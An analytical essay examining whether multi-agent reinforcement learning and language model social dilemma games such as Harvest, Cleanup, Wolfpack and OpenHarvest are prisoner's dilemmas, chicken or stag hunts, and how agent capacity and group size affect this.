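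The conclusion about dominance is only safe if both curves count co-players rather than all the non-taggers in the group.

If not tagging counts as cooperation, a dominant tagging policy implies both fear and greed. But a social dilemma also requires twelve non-taggers to do better than twelve taggers, and this doesn't follow from the position of the highest average. Invented numbers show why:

| Group | Each tagger | Each non-tagger | Average |
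|---|---|---|---|
| 12 taggers | 100 | – | 100 |
| 5 taggers, 7 non-taggers | 140 | 90 | 111 |
| 12 non-taggers | – | 80 | 80 |

The mixed group earns the most on average, and its taggers earn more than its non-taggers. Yet every agent would prefer a group where all tag to one where none do.

Perolat and colleagues don't compare these two ends when they discuss the diagram, but their other experiments suggest that the real game resembles the example. Skilled harvesters collected far more apples after they had learned to tag than before, and when the researchers disabled tagging, agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended.

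If the twelve non-taggers in the diagram did as badly, the game does not satisfy R > P. Swapping the labels wouldn't make it a dilemma, because tagging would then be the cooperative policy and no agent would have a reason to defect. A group of taggers would still get a lower total than a mixed group.

The game also doesn't meet Schelling's stricter definition of a many-person prisoner's dilemma, which requires both curves to rise with the number of cooperators. With more than five non-taggers, each additional one raised the taggers' returns but lowered the other non-taggers' returns, likely because non-taggers compete for the apples that no tagger is guarding.

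### Restraint in Harvest

Tagging is a poor measure of cooperation in a commons because it can protect the apples. Hughes and colleagues instead compare policies that differ in how they harvest. Harvest has five agents and a similar regrowth rule, and cooperators can't pick apples from thin patches. Agents can't remove each other from the game, but they can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

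Hughes and colleagues report that the resulting curves show Harvest is a social dilemma, but they don't say which type. Prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt all meet their definition of a social dilemma.

The regrowth rule suggests a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent reaches the last apple in a patch, and eating it is worth 1. If all five agents leave it alone, the patch will produce *k* more apples, which they will share equally. If the others don't show restraint, one of them will eat the apple as soon as this agent leaves it.

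- Against four greedy agents, eating the apple gives 1 and leaving it gives 0, so there is fear.
- Among four restrained agents, eating it gives 1 and leaving it gives *k*/5, so there is greed if *k* is below 5.
- If all five are restrained, each gets *k*/5. If all five are greedy, one of them gets the apple, an average of 1/5 each. Restraint is therefore better for the group if *k* is above 1.

The choice is a prisoner's dilemma when *k* is between 1 and 5. It is a stag hunt when *k* is above 5, because an agent whose co-players show restraint does better by sparing the apple too. Near the end of an episode *k* falls below 1, and nobody benefits from restraint. A whole episode combines many such choices, so the rule makes a prisoner's dilemma plausible for Harvest but doesn't guarantee it.

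### Why a lone cleaner can gain

In Cleanup, five agents eat apples that grow in a field at a rate that depends on the waste in a separate river. At each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 until it covers 40% of the river. No apples grow at that level, and the growth rate rises linearly as agents remove waste. In their appendix, Hughes and colleagues give the probability that an apple appears as 0.125*x*, where *x* must be the share of the waste capacity that is still free. They call *x* the saturation of the river, but read literally, that would make apples grow fastest when the river is dirtiest.

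Each episode of Cleanup starts with slightly too much waste for apples to grow. If nobody cleans, everyone earns nothing, so D(0) is zero. Leaving fines aside, a lone cleaner can't earn less than zero, which rules out fear. Hughes and colleagues report that Cleanup meets the definition of a social dilemma, which requires fear or greed. It must therefore have greed without fear, which is the chicken pattern.

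A lone cleaner gains if it gets even one apple, and it can spend part of the episode outside the river. If it clears 20 cells more than the minimum, the river takes about 40 steps to fill up again, during which apples can grow. The four free-riders are already in the field and will probably eat most of them, but the cleaner may still reach some.

In an invented example of how the rest of the curves might look, each of the first three cleaners makes 20 more apples grow, and further cleaners add none. A cleaner spends half its time in the river, so it gets half as many apples as a free-rider in the same group.

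| Co-players who clean (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(x), clean | 2.2 | 5.0 | 8.6 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| D(x), don't clean | 0 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 20.0 |
| D(x) − C(x) | −2.2 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 8.0 |

An agent does better by cleaning if at most one other agent cleans, and by free-riding if two or more do. Groups with exactly two cleaners are therefore stable. They produce 40 apples. A third cleaner would raise the total to 60, but would itself get 8.6 apples instead of the 10 it gets by free-riding.

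In a game like this, self-interested agents should do some cleaning, but not enough. Hughes and colleagues' ordinary learning agents failed to reach good outcomes for the group. When the researchers added a penalty for earning more than others, groups of five settled into having two agents do large amounts of cleaning. This result doesn't show that two cleaners would be stable among selfish agents, because the penalty changed what the agents were trying to maximise.

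The selfish agents may struggle partly because the benefit of cleaning is hard to learn. Cleaning earns no immediate reward, and Hughes and colleagues point out that defecting is always best over a short enough horizon. An agent that hasn't connected cleaning now with apples later will learn to stay in the field, even if cleaning when nobody else does would earn it more over a whole episode.

### People in Cleanup

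In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), 120 people played Cleanup in groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in which players could tell each other apart and track who had contributed, and seven in which they were largely anonymous. Half the groups started with the anonymous episodes. Players earned half a penny per point.

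People cleaned more when they were identifiable, and their groups earned more in total. An apple was worth the same number of points in both conditions, so the change came from what players knew about one another. McKee and colleagues found the same difference in learning agents that received a penalty for cleaning less than the group average and a much smaller one for cleaning more. The penalty affected the agents' learning but wasn't counted in the points they earned.

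Identifiable players also took turns in the river rather than dividing it into territories, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more. Taking turns is a natural solution to chicken, where the group needs some agents to clean but every agent would rather others did it.

A Schelling diagram can't represent a solution in which people clean for a while and then harvest, because they are neither permanent cleaners nor permanent free-riders.

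Human payoff curves are also harder to estimate than those of trained agents. A researcher can freeze an agent's policy and place it in any group, but people adapt to the group they are in. Researchers can instead sort people after an episode by how much they cleaned, but this can mislead. Skilled players might clean more and also harvest faster, which would make cleaning look more profitable than it is. Players might also clean more when the river is very dirty, which would make cleaning look less profitable than it is.

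McKee and colleagues note that players who contribute more generally earn less, because the river and the orchard are far apart. This is consistent with greed, but it comes from comparing different players, so it doesn't show what any one player would have earned by switching. They mainly compare people and agents on total cleaning, territories and turn-taking. The similarities are evidence that the agents model human behavior in Cleanup, but only indirect evidence that people face a game of chicken there.

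### Language models in both games

Guo and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for OpenHarvest and OpenCleanup using results from their GPT-6-Luna teams with assigned roles. For each mix of cooperators and defectors, they averaged the returns over three episodes.

In OpenHarvest, defecting gave a higher payoff than cooperating, however many co-players cooperated. Defection therefore dominates, and the game has both fear and greed. Universal cooperation still gave a higher payoff than universal defection, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

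OpenHarvest differs from Harvest in two ways that could affect this result. Apples that nobody eats eventually rot, and their trees then regrow whether or not other apples are nearby, which makes the orchard slightly harder to destroy. But apples also pass through three stages of ripeness, and each colour of apple is worth the most points at only one stage. A patient agent therefore risks losing an apple to a rival that eats it early for fewer points, which is a second reason for fear.

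The curves may understate what agents could earn through restraint. When five copies of GPT-6-Luna played OpenHarvest without assigned roles, they ate about half of their apples before the best stage and always stripped the orchard before the trial ended. The same model played the cooperators in the diagram, and if they also harvested too fast, more patient agents could have earned more.

Guo and colleagues found greed but no fear in OpenCleanup. A free-rider among four cooperators earned more than an agent in a group of five cooperators, and a lone cooperator among four defectors earned more than an agent in a group of five defectors. Their explanation is that apples grow only if someone cleans.

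This is a stronger test than the original Cleanup because these defectors were able to clean. But if a lone cooperator earns more than a defector among defectors, agents that want as many apples as possible have a selfish reason to clean, and the GPT-6-Luna defectors evidently didn't act on it enough. Defectors that understood their own interest better might clean more and raise D(0), and the game could then have fear after all.

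In one trial with an ordinary OpenCleanup team of GPT-6-Luna agents, one agent cleared 49 cells and ate no apples, while a teammate ate 39 apples without firing at the waste or entering the river. The gap between the cleaner and the free-rider doesn't show whether the cleaner would have gained by stopping, because without its cleaning there might have been very few apples to eat.

Guo and colleagues also formed teams of five different models. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped cleaning. Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The pattern fits greed, but the models also differ in skill, so their returns don't lie on the same pair of curves.

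Each estimate of fear in the diagrams comes from a single cooperator in each of three episodes, and each estimate of greed from a single defector. The maps and hidden rules also differed between episodes, so small gaps at either end of a diagram could easily reverse with other maps and rules. A consistent gap across the whole OpenHarvest diagram is less likely to be chance.

### The boat race

In the boat race, each agent's return depends mainly on the partner in its boat, so the game is neither a commons nor a public good in the usual sense. In Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' version, apples lie along the river and on the far bank. Those on the bank disappear when the time for the race runs out, so a faster crossing leaves more time to eat. Any agent still in its boat when time runs out is removed for the rest of the episode.

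The Schelling diagram shows how many points an agent earns in an episode of eight races when it joins five others, some of which always paddle while the rest always flail. When three of the five paddle, the agent averages about 800 points if it paddles and about 490 if it flails.

This gap of 310 points shows that defecting doesn't dominate, but it can't establish a stag hunt because it comes from the middle of the diagram. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that paddling is better when paddlers are common and flailing is better when they are rare. This is fear without greed, which supports their stag hunt label.

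The rules explain why there is fear but no greed. A single flailer is enough to slow a boat, so an agent that flails beside a paddler slows its own boat and gets nothing in return. If its partner flails, the boat is slow anyway, and the agent keeps losing half a point if it paddles.

If pairs form at random, a paddler's chance of being paired with another paddler is *x*/5. A paddler's return should therefore rise steadily with *x*, while a flailer's should stay roughly level because its boat is always slow. The curves would then cross once. Paddling is already well ahead at *x* = 3, so the tipping point is below 3.

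The same assumptions allow a rough check that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. At *x* = 3, a paddler has a paddling partner 60% of the time, so

0.6*R* + 0.4*S* ≈ 800.

If flailers always earn about 490, then *P* is about 490 and fear requires *S* to be lower. *R* must therefore be above 1,000, at least twice *P*.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues chose a stag hunt in advance to study partner choice in populations where cooperation is common. Their diagram shows that trained agents can produce the intended payoffs in an environment designed this way. It provides little evidence about how often stag hunts arise in environments not designed to contain one.

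### Nine more environments in SocialJax

OpenHarvest and OpenCleanup grew out of *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier suite by an overlapping team. *SocialJax* provides nine environments for reinforcement learning agents, including a version of Cleanup and three versions of the commons game. It reports that Schelling diagrams confirm the social dilemma properties of these environments, but it uses Hughes and colleagues' definition, so a confirmed dilemma can be of any type.

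The rules of the other five environments suggest that the suite contains more than one type:

| Environment | Rule | What the rule suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Taking a coin of the other agent's colour imposes a penalty on that agent | Greed and fear |
| Coop Mining | One agent can mine iron, but gold needs several agents and pays each of them more | Fear without greed |
| Mushrooms | Blue mushrooms reward only the other agents | Greed and fear |
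| Gift Refinement | Tokens become more valuable when an agent gives them away | Greed, and fear if nobody returns gifts |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Agents collect "cooperate" or "defect" tokens, and encounters pay according to a prisoner's dilemma table | Greed and fear |

These are predictions, and measuring returns over whole episodes could show that they are wrong. In the Arena, for example, an agent has to find tokens before it can use them. If "defect" tokens were much harder to collect, an agent that sought them would have fewer encounters. The returns over an episode might then not form a prisoner's dilemma, even though the payoff table for each encounter still would.

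Guo and colleagues report that agents train at least 50 times faster in this suite than in Melting Pot, an earlier collection of multi-agent environments, run with its standard software. Repeating a diagram with newly trained policies therefore takes less time, and doing so would help to distinguish real gaps between the curves from differences between training runs.

### Public goods and commons

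A lone cooperator can gain in a public goods environment such as Cleanup, because it gets a share of what it creates. It will usually lose in a commons such as Harvest, because others can take what it leaves behind. This is the simplest explanation for why fear is absent in Cleanup and OpenCleanup but present in OpenHarvest.

Whether an environment involves a public good or a commons doesn't by itself determine the type of dilemma, though. If apples grew in Cleanup only after three agents had cleaned, a lone cleaner would waste its time and might also miss apples elsewhere, so the public good would have fear. A commons could have no greed if overharvesting did enough damage to the harvester's own future supply.

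The two Cleanup games provide the best evidence that a label can stay the same when the learner changes. Hughes and colleagues' handicapped neural networks and Guo and colleagues' prompted language models are prone to different errors, but both produced greed without fear, so neither kind of error is likely to explain the pattern on its own.

But the games share the rule that matters most for fear, which is that the river starts too dirty for apples to grow. If everyone defects, the agents get little or no reward unless some "defectors" clean. The agreement between the games shows that this rule has a similar effect on two very different kinds of agent, but it doesn't show that public goods in general are games of chicken.

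There is less evidence for the other labels. OpenHarvest supports a prisoner's dilemma reading of Harvest, but it adds rules about ripeness and rotting, so it tests a related game rather than the same one. The boat race and the tagging diagram each come from a single study. All six of these papers share an author, Joel Leibo, and several of the environments are adaptations of one another. The labels would be better supported if an independent team trained its own cooperators and defectors in the original games and found the same signs for fear and greed.

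## Does the capacity of the agents change the dilemma?

Cleanup was classified as chicken with both handicapped neural networks and prompted language models, so a dilemma can stay the same when the type of learner changes. It might still depend on how capable the learners are. In a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues kept the rules of Gathering and Wolfpack fixed and varied the size of the agents' neural networks, how steeply the agents discounted future rewards, and how much past experience they stored for training. Each time they measured defection, which means firing at the rival in Gathering and hunting alone in Wolfpack.

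### Larger networks in two games

The default network has two hidden layers of 32 units each. These units compute intermediate values between what the agent sees and its estimates for the eight actions. A network with more units can represent more complicated behavior, so Leibo and colleagues suggest treating the number of units as the agent's cognitive capacity.

Larger networks had opposite effects in the two games. In Gathering, agents with larger networks fired more, and DeepMind reports that this held at every level of scarcity tested. In Wolfpack, agents with larger networks hunted alone less often.

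Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each policy is to learn. In Gathering, a peaceful agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but an aggressor has to aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter only has to follow the prey, while a pack hunter must also take account of where its partner is. A small network can learn the easier policy in each game, and a larger one can also learn the harder policy.

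The explanation is plausible, but other effects of size could contribute. A larger network may also collect apples faster, which leaves fewer on the map and makes removing a rival more valuable. Peaceful gathering also takes some skill, since two efficient agents have to avoid heading for the same apple. Rewarding small networks directly for hitting a rival could test the explanation. If they still aimed badly, lack of capacity would be the likely reason.

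Researchers often treat network size as a technical setting. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) compared networks of 64 and 128 units, also by measuring behaviour, and chose the larger because its cooperation rates were more consistent.

### The case against relying on the matrix

Leibo and colleagues use the network result to argue that a payoff matrix leaves out an important factor, how hard each policy is to learn. Agents responded to greater capacity in opposite ways in the two games. Both games can have prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so someone who saw only the matrices would have expected the same response in each. Changing R, P, S or T can't supply the missing information, because those values describe only the policies' payoffs.

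The comparison between the two games is loose because Wolfpack formed all three dilemmas depending on its settings. The network-size plot covers a range of group bonuses, some of which may have produced stag hunts. Mutual cooperation is stable in a stag hunt, so more capable wolves would plausibly reach it more often. A stricter test would vary network size only in settings where both games are prisoner's dilemmas with similar greed and fear.

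If Wolfpack was a prisoner's dilemma at those settings, the result is puzzling. Defecting then earns more reward whatever the partner does, so a better learner should discover defection more reliably. Perhaps the wolves had not learned the best response to their partner, or perhaps the larger networks hunted together so well that defecting no longer earned more, in which case capacity had changed the dilemma as well as the behaviour.

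### Discounting and stored experience

Each of the other two changes had the same effect in both games. Less discounting generally led to more defection, and more stored experience led to less defection.

The default agent stores its latest 100,000 steps of experience, or about 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each, and trains on random samples from this store. Leibo and colleagues compared this with a store of 1 million steps, or about 1,000 episodes. They suggest that the larger store makes it easier to dodge in Gathering and gives wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate.

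"Capacity" covers more than one quantity. In Gathering, a larger network made agents more aggressive, while a larger store of experience made them less so. Discounting differs from both because it changes what the agent is trying to maximise rather than how well it can do so.

### How skill can move the payoffs

These plots all show learned behaviour. Leibo and colleagues estimated payoff matrices for different environment settings, but not for each network size, discount factor or store of experience. To find out whether network size changes the dilemma, they would have needed cooperators and defectors of each size, and a separate payoff matrix for each size.

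Those matrices are likely to differ because R, P, S and T are the average returns of particular policies, which can change when agents carry out the same intention more skilfully, even if the rules stay fixed.

An invented Wolfpack example shows how capacity can change the dilemma. A solo capture is worth 1, and a joint capture is worth 1.5 to each wolf. Hunting alone is easy, so two solitary hunters make 6 solo captures each, whatever their capacity. In a mixed pair, the solitary hunter makes 9 solo captures and the pack hunter makes 2. Only the number of joint captures by two pack hunters depends on capacity.

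| Joint captures by two pack hunters | R | T | S | P | Greed | Fear | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 4 | no dilemma, because R < P |
| 5 | 7.5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 4 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 9 | 13.5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | −4.5 | 4 | stag hunt |

Two wolves that are bad at hunting together would do better if both hunted alone. With more than 4 joint captures, the pair does better by cooperating, but each wolf still gains by defecting. With more than 6, a wolf does best to cooperate if its partner does. Greater skill has then removed the incentive to exploit a cooperating partner (greed), as a larger bonus also can.

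In Gathering, skill could create a dilemma instead. In the earlier example with 10 apples, greed and fear both equal 5*a* − 1, where *a* is the share of the episode for which an aggressor keeps a peaceful rival off the field. An agent with poor aim might manage only 10%, which makes greed and fear −0.5, so it has no reason to attack. If an agent aims well enough to reach 60%, greed and fear rise to 2 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

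These examples would produce the behaviour that Leibo and colleagues observed, with more capable agents fighting more in Gathering and hunting together more in Wolfpack. But the same behaviour could arise if the payoffs between trained policies stayed the same and small networks failed to learn one of the policies.

### Payoffs in the commons game

Perolat and colleagues come closer to measuring how capacity affects payoffs. Their Schelling diagram for a twelve-agent commons game compares agents with small networks to agents with large ones. The small network has one hidden layer of 5 units, and the large one has two layers of 32. The small network has about 6,400 adjustable weights and the large one about 41,700, assuming every unit in the first layer receives every colour value in the agent's view.

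A second diagram compares discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99. A removed agent stays out for 25 steps. An apple 25 steps away counts for about 7% of an immediate one at a discount factor of 0.9, but 78% at 0.99. An agent with the lower factor therefore gives little weight to most of what it could gain by removing a rival.

Both diagrams show the payoffs from choosing what kind of learner to be. In the first, the gap between the curves shows the advantage of having a large network, and their slopes show how one agent's large network affects everyone else. Such a diagram could reveal a dilemma about capacity, in which each agent gains from a larger network but all do worse when everyone has one. It can't show whether capacity changes the dilemma between tagging and not tagging. That would require separate tagging diagrams for small and large networks.

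Perolat and colleagues drew tagging diagrams at different stages of training, which is a rougher way to vary skill. After 500 episodes, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered the returns of all the other agents. By episode 3,000, the taggers' returns instead rose with the number of non-taggers once there were more than five, although the rules were the same.

A likely reason is that the agents had learned what the beam was for. Early in training, an agent that fires wastes time it could spend harvesting, and its wide beam can remove other harvesters by accident, so replacing it with a non-tagger increases competition for the apples. Later, taggers know how to keep others away from the apples, so each of them benefits from facing one fewer tagger.

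The early curves also rule out a social dilemma in which not tagging counts as cooperation. If each additional non-tagger lowers the others' returns, a non-tagger does worse among eleven non-taggers than among eleven taggers. C(11) is then less than C(0), which violates the second condition for a dilemma.

The later curves probably don't form a dilemma either, so training changed the incentives but didn't clearly turn one of the three dilemmas into another. Some of the change may come from the labels, since the agents labelled "taggers" may hardly have used their beams early on.

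### Memory and reasoning in games with fixed payoffs

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 vary the memory or capability of language models in social dilemmas. In many of them, the researchers write the payoff rules, so a more capable model may behave differently but can't change the dilemma.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) measured how often models cooperate as they see more of the past play. In a prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time with a history length of 1, but only 25% with a length of 80. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost all the time at every length. In another game, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 100% of the time with no history, 0.2% with a length of 1, 99.3% with 3, and 0% with 5. Longer memory affects some models, but not in a consistent direction.

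This memory also differs from the kind in Gathering. A language model reads the history while choosing an action, whereas Leibo and colleagues' agents use stored experience only to train their networks.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models with stronger reasoning abilities cooperated less in a public goods game where agents could join an institution that enforces contributions at a cost. It contrasts this with GovSim, a 2024 test in which smaller models often took too much to sustain a shared resource. Both studies measured behaviour, and greater capability went with less cooperation in the first setting and more in the second.

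Comparing language models is a poor way to isolate the effect of capacity, because the models also differ in how their developers trained them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that the provider explained more of the variation in cooperation than model size, reasoning ability or generation. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5% and 6.3%. A difference in cooperation between two providers' models may therefore have little to do with their capacity.

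*CoopEval* (2026) measures payoffs and tabulates them for a game in which each player chooses a language model to play on its behalf. Like Perolat and colleagues' network diagrams, these tables can show which agent is worth choosing, but they don't give separate cooperator and defector payoffs for each level of capability.

### Does sophistication help when resources are scarce?

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with room for one to six of them. Agents that tried to use it scored +1 if there was room for all who tried, and −1 otherwise. Agents that held back scored the reverse. Johnson varied whether the agents ran different small language models, adapted through reinforcement learning, and formed groups. He measured how often demand exceeded capacity and how often individual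 agents won, but did not sort policies into cooperators and defectors.

The most sophisticated populations overloaded the resource more than the simplest one did when it had room for fewer than about half the agents, and less when it had room for more. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps.

The result under scarcity depends heavily on the baseline. In the simplest population, each agent tries to use the resource with a probability equal to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents. Agents in the other populations don't know the capacity. When the resource has room for only one agent, the simplest population overloads it in about 26% of rounds, and the population that forms groups does so in 91.5%. Some of that difference may come from building the capacity into the simple agents' rule rather than from the other agents'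 sophistication.

### Language models in simulated worlds

In simulated worlds, a model also needs the skill to carry out its intentions. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) tested small language models in seven-agent versions of Cleanup and Commons Harvest. Before training, the models scored zero in both. The study measures team returns, not payoffs for cooperators and defectors. But if agents earned nothing whether they intended to cooperate or defect, all their estimated payoffs would be zero, and a researcher would find no dilemma even though more capable agents might face one in the same world.

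Guo and colleagues compared eight models, running each in teams of five copies. The table shows some of their results for OpenHarvest, where an apple's value depends on its colour and ripeness.

| Model | Hidden payoffs known by the end | Apples eaten at the best stage | Points per apple | Return per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 |
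| GPT-6-Luna | 63% | 42% | 0.66 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 0.61 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 0.61 | 8.3 |

Neither better knowledge of the rules nor a larger model guaranteed a higher return. GPT-6-Sol correctly identified slightly more of the payoffs than Claude but earned about a quarter less. Qwen3.5-4B did as well as Gemma 4 31B, which has nearly eight times as many parameters.

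Claude's agents earned about 52% more than GPT-6-Luna's. Dividing the returns by the points per apple suggests that Claude's agents ate about 19% more apples and earned 27% more points from each. More than half of their advantage therefore came from eating apples at a more valuable stage, which takes knowledge and timing as well as restraint.

Results from OpenCleanup suggest how skill could change a payoff curve. From the second trial on, agents that knew two or three tool recipes cleaned about 15.6 cells per 100 steps spent on crafting tools or cleaning, compared with 9.3 for agents that knew only one. At those rates, cleaning 30 cells would take the more skilled agents about 190 steps of a 400-step trial and the less skilled agents about 320. The more skilled agents would have far more time left to eat apples, so their return from cooperating could be higher. Greed might then shrink, unless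 free-riders gained just as much from the cleaner river.

Guo and colleagues measured behaviour and returns for all eight models but drew payoff curves only for GPT-6-Luna. In their mixed teams, Claude's return in OpenHarvest fell to about the level of the others. Researchers could test whether more capable cooperators face a different dilemma there by placing one greedy Claude agent among four restrained ones. If the greedy agent earned less than an agent in a fully restrained team, Claude agents would lack the incentive to be greedy that was found with GPT-6-Luna.

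## Does the size of the group change the dilemma?

In theory it can, as a linear public goods game shows. Each of N agents has 1 point, which it either keeps or puts in a common pot. The pot triples whatever it receives and pays it out equally to all N agents, including those who gave nothing. If x co-players contribute,

C(x) = 3(x + 1)/N and D(x) = 3x/N + 1.

The difference C(x) − D(x) is 3/N − 1, whatever the others do. With two agents, a contributor gives 1 point and gets back 1.5, a gain of 0.5, so there is no dilemma. With three agents, it breaks even. With five, it gets back 0.6 and loses 0.4, although each agent would end with 3 points if all contributed and 1 if nobody did. The five-agent game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and it differs from the two-agent game only in how many agents share the pot.

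*Group-size dependent synergy in heterogeneous populations* (2022) gives the general rule that cooperators can survive only if the multiplier exceeds the group size. Once the group size exceeds the multiplier, adding more agents makes the dilemma more severe but doesn't change its type. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures severity by letting agents exchange rewards. Each agent keeps a fraction s of what it earns and splits the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. For this public goods game it is 3/N, so agents can keep up to about 60% of their own rewards in a group of five, but only 30% in a group of ten.

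Group size can also change the type when success depends on a threshold. In the earlier example, a project needed three contributors out of five, paid everyone 10 and cost each contributor 4. That game had both fear and greed. With only three agents and the same threshold, the payoffs are:

| Co-players who contribute (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C(x), contribute | −4 | −4 | 6 |
| D(x), don't contribute | 0 | 0 | 0 |

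Greed has disappeared because the project now needs every agent, so nobody can free-ride. Fear remains, so the game is a stag hunt. Adding a fourth agent would bring greed back, since it could earn 10 instead of 6 by leaving the work to the other three.

### What else grows with the group?

Both examples kept a number fixed as the group grew, namely the multiplier in the public goods game and the number of agents the project needed. If the multiplier were 0.6N instead of 3, contributing would cost an agent 0.4 points at every group size, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma even with two agents. If the project always needed everyone, it could remain a stag hunt at any size.

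Raising the threshold in proportion to the group's size preserves the signs of fear and greed, but it can make cooperation harder to learn. A project that needs six contributors out of ten has the same fear and greed as one that needs three out of five. But if all the co-players contribute with the same probability, the most an agent can expect to gain from contributing falls from the 3.75 points calculated earlier for the group of five to 2.6 in the group of ten, while contributing still takes 4 points.

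The value of later contributions matters too. Suppose the pot triples the first contribution, and each later one is worth 1.5 times the one before. Among five agents, the first contributor still gets back 0.6 points, so there is fear. The fifth gets back about 3, so there is no greed, and the game is a stag hunt. In a group of ten, the last contributor would get back about 11.5. *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024) finds that larger groups can promote cooperation when contributions reinforce one another, although moderate-sized groups do poorly.

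In some games, group size can't change the type of dilemma. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which agents play a separate prisoner's dilemma with each neighbour and add up the payoffs. If everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, greed is (N − 1)(T − R) and fear is (N − 1)(P − S), so both stay positive however large the group is. But Harvest, the paper notes, has no explicit decomposition into pairwise games. A payoff matrix for two agents in Harvest therefore can't establish which dilemma twelve agents would face there.

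In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) analyse long-term collective action under the risk of a collapse. They find that, with many actors, the game changes at a fixed collapse impact per actor, regardless of the public good's multiplier. Predicting the effect of a larger group therefore requires knowing how quantities such as thresholds, resource supply and map size change as the group grows.

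### One harvester or twelve?

In the commons game, Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent learned to harvest sustainably, while groups depleted the apples. Where the researchers report the group size, it is twelve agents. This comparison doesn't show that the additional agents created the dilemma, because the maps differed too. The single agent learned on a small map, where even one agent moving at random sometimes takes every apple. The groups played on a much larger map, which the researchers designed so that one agent couldn't strip it but several could fairly easily.

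A lone agent on the large map would have left apples uncollected whatever it had learned, so the comparison can't separate the effect of group size from that of the map. It also provides no evidence about fear or greed, because a lone agent has no one to cooperate with or defect against.

The regrowth rule suggests that group size could matter. In the earlier example, an agent finds the last apple in a patch, and sparing it lets k more grow. If all N agents show restraint, sparing the apple gives each of them k/N points. With k = 4, each agent gets 2 points in a group of two and 0.8 in a group of five. Eating the apple gives 1 point, so greed is absent with two agents and present with five. Fear is present in both cases, so the choice changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma as the group grows from two to five.

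In this example, the dilemma depends on how many agents share the patch. Twelve agents might face the same choice as two if the map had six times as many patches and each pair stayed at its own patch.

### Tagging and the effective group size

The number of agents in a game can also differ from the number harvesting at any moment. Suppose each of the twelve agents in the commons game is tagged ten times in a 1,000-step episode, and each tag removes it for 25 steps. Each agent then misses 250 steps, and on average nine are active. Perolat and colleagues argue that tagging protects the apples by reducing this effective population size.

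With tagging disabled, agents collected their apples considerably earlier in the episode, on average, and often ran out. This fits the explanation, but besides reducing the number of harvesters, tagging lets agents defend territories and takes up time they could spend harvesting. A cleaner test would disable tagging and instead remove agents at random for the same share of the episode as tagging did. If the apples then lasted as long as they do with tagging, the smaller number of active harvesters would be enough to explain the effect.

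Effective group size also makes the Schelling diagram for tagging harder to interpret. Replacing taggers with non-taggers probably leaves more agents active, so moving along the horizontal axis changes both the mix of policies and the number of harvesters.

### Adding agents one at a time

Willis and colleagues come closer to testing group size. In Melting Pot's version of Harvest, they started with one learning agent and added others one by one until there were seven. They trained the agents for 9,000 episodes at each stage and repeated the process with five random seeds.

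Outcomes stayed good in every run with two to four agents, but with five to seven, the agents quickly ate all the apples and the total reward collapsed. The researchers attribute this to each agent getting the full benefit of an apple it eats while sharing the loss from slower regrowth with everyone else. An agent's share of that loss shrinks as the group grows.

A change from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma could produce this pattern. These agents had first learned to harvest alone, and in a stag hunt restrained agents have no reason to become greedy while the others stay restrained. But the researchers drew payoff curves only for the full group of seven, where defecting was always better for the individual and the game was a prisoner's dilemma. The smaller groups may also have faced a prisoner's dilemma, but not learned to gain by defecting.

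Agents also played in the largest groups last, after the most training. In another experiment, agents that went straight from playing alone to playing in a group of seven also failed to reach cooperative outcomes when they kept all their own rewards. The failure therefore didn't depend on the gradual build-up, but a group of four trained for equally long would have been a useful comparison.

Resources per agent are harder to rule out as an explanation. The map has four large patches and two small ones, so up to four agents could each have a large patch to themselves. The collapse began at five agents. This may be a coincidence, but we would also expect it if crowding at the patches mattered more than the total number of agents.

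For Cleanup, Willis and colleagues multiplied the growth rates of apples and pollution by n/7, where n is the number of agents, "to maintain the incentive structure". Total reward then rose steadily as they added agents and did not collapse.

Even so, the scaling may not preserve the dilemma. With seven agents, at least two must clean at once to reduce the pollution, which means one agent cleans at more than half the rate at which pollution arrives. With three agents, pollution arrives three sevenths as fast, so one cleaner should be able to keep up. A lone cleaner could make apples grow in a group of three but not in a group of seven. Since fear depends on what a lone cleaner earns, the two group sizes could form different dilemmas.

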